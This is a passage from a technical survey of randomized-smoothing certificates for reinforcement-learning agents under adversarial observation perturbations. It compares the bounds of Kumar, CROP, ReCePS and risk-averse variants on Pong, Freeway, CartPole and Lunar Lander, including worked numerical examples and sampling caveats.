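4. Repeat this from the end of the run to the beginning, until the adversary spends the whole budget on a single number in the first observation.

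An adversary that has spent everything at the first step has nothing left to decide, so the original bound applies.

Reacting can still do more damage in a particular environment, as in the roadworks example. The theorem covers the worst environment and policy consistent with $p$, where reacting gives no advantage. The proof also allows random environments and agents with memory, and it doesn't require a list of states.

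Kumar and colleagues also show that the bound cannot be improved without further information. In their example, a one-step game gives a reward of $c$ if the noisy value of one reading is below a threshold and zero otherwise. An adversary that uses its whole budget on that reading lowers the probability of receiving the reward to exactly the bound.

### From probabilities to average returns

Applying the formula at each return level gives a lower bound on the average return. If returns are whole numbers from 0 up, the average is the sum of the probabilities of earning at least 1, at least 2, and so on. Suppose an agent earns at least 1 with probability 0.99 and 2 with probability 0.90, for an average of 1.89. With $B = \sigma$, the guaranteed probabilities are 0.91 and 0.61, so the average return under attack is at least 1.52.

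The tester has to estimate these probabilities from samples. Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 runs and 95% confidence, for which a standard inequality puts the estimates for all levels simultaneously within 1.4 percentage points of the true values. This margin greatly weakens the guarantee when $p$ is close to 1. If all 10,000 runs succeed, the inequality gives a lower bound on $p$ of only 0.986, and the guarantee at $B = 2\sigma$ is 0.58. An exact calculation for a single level gives a lower bound of 0.9997 and a guarantee of 0.92.

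More sampling strengthens the guarantee only slowly. The guarantee falls to one half at a budget of about $3.4\sigma$ after 10,000 flawless runs, and at $4.5\sigma$ after a million.

### Results on games and control tasks

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on Pong, Freeway, CartPole and Mountain Car, in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. Their Pong game ended after one point, which usually took about 100 steps. The two Atari games, Pong and Freeway, included some randomness in how the agent's actions took effect, because in a deterministic game an agent could memorise a winning sequence of actions and ignore its observations. At the speeds they report, 10,000 episodes would take a little over an hour for Pong and just under four hours for Freeway.

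In one-point Pong and CartPole, the noisy agent's guaranteed average reward was higher than the average an ordinary agent achieved under attack. The attack saved its perturbation budget for steps where a wrong action would greatly reduce the estimated Q-value. A similar attack on the noisy agents did much less harm than the guarantee allowed for, and Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the guarantee was loose or the attack was weak. The noise makes attacking harder because each action depends on a single draw, so a perturbation that works on average can fail at the step where it is needed.

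The method failed on a full game of Pong, which continues until one player has 21 points. The bound has to cover environments in which one early mistake ruins the rest of the episode, but each point in Pong is nearly independent of the earlier ones, so an adversary must attack many points separately. The budget it needs grows with the square root of the number of points attacked, while the amount of noise the agent can tolerate stays the same.

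If the limit is per step, bounding each point separately would help. With the numbers in the table above and 100 steps per point, the agent would win each point under attack with probability at least 0.91, however many points the game had. This bound requires the agent to have a 99% chance of winning each point without an attack, regardless of how the previous point ended.

### Mean and percentile bounds in CROP

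Besides its tree search, CROP includes two bounds based on sampling whole noisy runs. Both assume a per-step limit of $\varepsilon$. If returns lie between $J_{\min}$ and $J_{\max}$, an attack can lower the average return by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{(J_{\max} - J_{\min})\,\varepsilon\sqrt T}{\sigma}.$$

For an agent that earns 1 with probability 0.99 and 0 otherwise, this bound guarantees an average of $0.99 - 0.80 = 0.19$ over 100 steps, whereas Kumar and colleagues' formula gives 0.91. Over 400 steps the bound is $-0.61$, below the obvious lower bound of zero. Its constant is twice as large as necessary, but even halving it would give only 0.59 for 100 steps. The bound applies the steepest possible decline everywhere, although a probability near 1 falls slowly at first. Wu and colleagues themselves consider it too loose to be useful.

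Their other bound concerns percentiles. The $q$-th percentile of the return under attack is at least the $q'$-th percentile without an attack, where

$$q' = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(q) - \varepsilon\sqrt T/\sigma\big)$$

and both percentiles are written as fractions. For $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, the median return under attack over 100 steps is at least the 16th percentile without an attack. Over 400 steps it is at least the 2.3rd percentile. Over 1,600 steps, the formula requires the 0.003rd percentile, and 10,000 runs are too few to estimate it. For a given amount of noise and number of runs, there is therefore a largest $\varepsilon$ that the method can certify.

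In Pong, Wu and colleagues found that a $\sigma$ between 0.01 and 0.03 suited most agents. In their 500-step runs, even $\sigma = 0.03$ limits the certifiable $\varepsilon$ to about 0.005, which is little more than changing a single pixel by one grey level in each frame. Freeway agents tolerated much more noise, and more noise steadily improved the guarantee for the robustly trained ones.

$R_{\mathrm{wc}}$ is an average, so a bound on the median does not bound it. An agent that crashes in 49% of its runs can still have a perfect median. Wu and colleagues say that their sampling bounds don't apply to reactive adversaries. But their percentile formula is equivalent to the bound of Kumar and colleagues, whose later proof extends it to these adversaries.

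### Replacing the perturbations with a divergence ball

*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) bounds the average return directly. Let $P$ be the probability distribution of the noisy agent's runs without an attack, and $Q$ the distribution under attack. An $f$-divergence measures how far apart they are by averaging a convex function $f$ of the ratio of their probabilities. The method computes the largest divergence $\rho$ that the adversary's budget allows, then bounds the average return for all distributions within $\rho$ of $P$. This divergence ball is a relaxation because it contains every distribution the adversary can cause and usually others.

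The lowest average return $R$ over the ball equals

$$\max_{\nu > 0,\ \eta}\ \nu\Big(\eta - \mathbb{E}_P\big[f^*(\eta + \rho - R/\nu)\big]\Big), \qquad f^*(y) = \max_{x \ge 0}\,\big(xy - f(x)\big).$$

This version, called the dual, has only two unknowns, $\nu$ and $\eta$, while the original problem involves infinitely many distributions. It also uses only runs without an attack. Any values of $\nu$ and $\eta$ give a valid lower bound, so an imperfect optimiser can only make the bound looser. Mu and colleagues choose them using 1,000 runs, then compute the bound on 10,000 new runs at 99% confidence.

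The strength of the guarantee depends on the choice of divergence. Total variation distance is the largest change in the probability of any event. For normal noise and $B = \sigma$ it is 0.38, which guarantees only that a success probability of 0.99 stays above about 0.61, while the exact formula gives 0.91. The hockey-stick divergence limits how far an event's new probability can exceed $\lambda$ times its original probability. With $\lambda = 6.2$ and $B = \sigma$, the excess is at most 0.03. A failure probability of 0.01 can then rise to at most $6.2 \times 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.092$, so the success probability is at least about 0.91, which matches the exact formula.

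Mu and colleagues use the hockey-stick divergence for $\ell_2$ budgets and total variation for $\ell_1$ budgets. Total variation gives an unnecessarily loose bound. A perturbation's $\ell_2$ size is never larger than its $\ell_1$ size, so the exact formula for an $\ell_2$ budget of $B$ also holds for an $\ell_1$ budget of $B$. Their printed formula for the total variation distance must also contain a mistake, because it gives 0.32 instead of 0 when there is no perturbation. The framework can also handle an adversary that replaces a limited number of actions, if the agent sometimes chooses actions at random.

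In their experiments, Mu and colleagues obtained higher guarantees than Kumar and colleagues' method gives, especially in Freeway with large budgets. With unlimited samples, no valid method that uses only the distribution of returns could guarantee more than Kumar and colleagues' bound, because an adversary reaches that bound at every level simultaneously in an environment where a higher reading always means a lower return. The difference must come from how the methods treat sampling error or from a mistake.

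A possible explanation is that the dual depends on the lowest possible return, while the published algorithm uses only sampled returns. Suppose a noisy agent crashes once in 100,000 runs. A sample of 10,000 runs will probably contain no crash, but an adversary with $B = 4\sigma$ may be able to make the agent crash in 40% of runs. If the method used the lowest sampled return as the lowest possible return, its guarantee could be too high, particularly for large budgets.

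### Returns that penalise variation

An average return can hide occasional disasters. Li and colleagues apply the same approach to

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big], \qquad \beta < 0,$$

which is roughly the average return plus $\beta/2$ times its variance. The more negative $\beta$ is, the more this measure penalises variation. With $\beta = -0.1$, a certain return of 10 is worth 10, but an even chance of 0 or 20 is worth only 5.7. The method replaces each sampled return with its exponential, solves the dual problem, and allows for sampling error at 99% confidence.

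Li and colleagues assume that the adversary perturbs only the first observation. This assumption is harmless for $\ell_2$ budgets because Kumar and colleagues' theorem limits how much even a reactive adversary can change the probability of any event. The same limit therefore applies to the hockey-stick divergence and total variation distance.

They tested agents on Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft on a pad) with $\sigma = 0.05$, CartPole with $\sigma = 0.2$, and a machine-replacement problem with $\sigma = 0.5$. They varied $\beta$ separately in training and in evaluation. The certified values fell or stayed level as the budget grew. Agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified values than agents trained on the average return, even when the evaluation used the ordinary average. In Lunar Lander, the certified values rose as the training $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7, then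 fell at −0.8. CartPole showed a similar rise and fall.

The machine-replacement problem suggests a reason. A machine wears out gradually, and repairing it costs 2, or 5 after it has failed completely. The best policy is to repair the machine once its wear passes some threshold. Training with more risk aversion lowers this threshold. If an agent reads a wear of 8 as 6, it waits if its threshold is 7 but repairs the machine if its threshold is 5. But if the threshold is too low, the agent makes unnecessary repairs, and the certified value falls again.

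Risk-averse training had the greatest advantage at large budgets, but the Lunar Lander results at those budgets need caution. The budgets went up to 1, or 20 times $\sigma$. At a budget of 0.3, even 10,000 flawless runs would guarantee a success probability of only 0.5%. Beyond that point, a valid certificate is close to the lowest value the agent could receive. Differences between agents at such budgets are therefore weak evidence of how well they resist perturbations.

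### What the noise costs

All these guarantees apply to the noisy agent, not the original one. Suppose an agent steers correctly except when a reading falls within a band 0.001 wide. Noise with $\sigma = 0.2$ puts the reading in that band at most 0.2% of the time, so the noisy agent can have a strong guarantee. An adversary facing the original agent can move a nearby reading into the band every time. The certificate therefore holds only if the agent is deployed with the noise.

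The noise usually makes the agent play worse, so choosing $\sigma$ involves a trade-off. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability 0.99 at $\sigma = 0.2$ and 0.90 at $\sigma = 0.4$.

| Total budget $B$ | Guarantee with $\sigma = 0.2$ | Guarantee with $\sigma = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.24 |

The larger $\sigma$ is better only for large budgets, and by then neither guarantee is strong.

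Training can reduce how much the noise harms the agent's performance. The usual approach is to train the agent with the same noise it will face later. *CAMP in the Odyssey* adds a term to the training objective that rewards larger certified radii. This term can distort the agent's Q-values, so a separate reference network learns Q-values in the ordinary way, and the agent learns to imitate that network's actions. The method achieved up to twice the certified return of earlier training methods.

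The confidence level applies to the whole certificate, so at 95% confidence the sampling procedure produces an incorrect certificate at most one time in 20. A tester who certifies seven agents at 99% confidence and keeps the best can be only 93% confident in the result, unless they certify the chosen agent again on new runs. The sampled runs must also come from the environment where the agent will operate, because the bound doesn't account for differences between a simulator and reality.

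The guarantee also requires that the adversary can't predict the noise. The adversary may know all the earlier noise values, but it must choose each perturbation without knowing the noise that the agent will add to it. If the adversary can guess the seed of the agent's random number generator, it can subtract the noise in advance or look for a draw that already pushes the agent close to a bad action, and the guarantee no longer holds.
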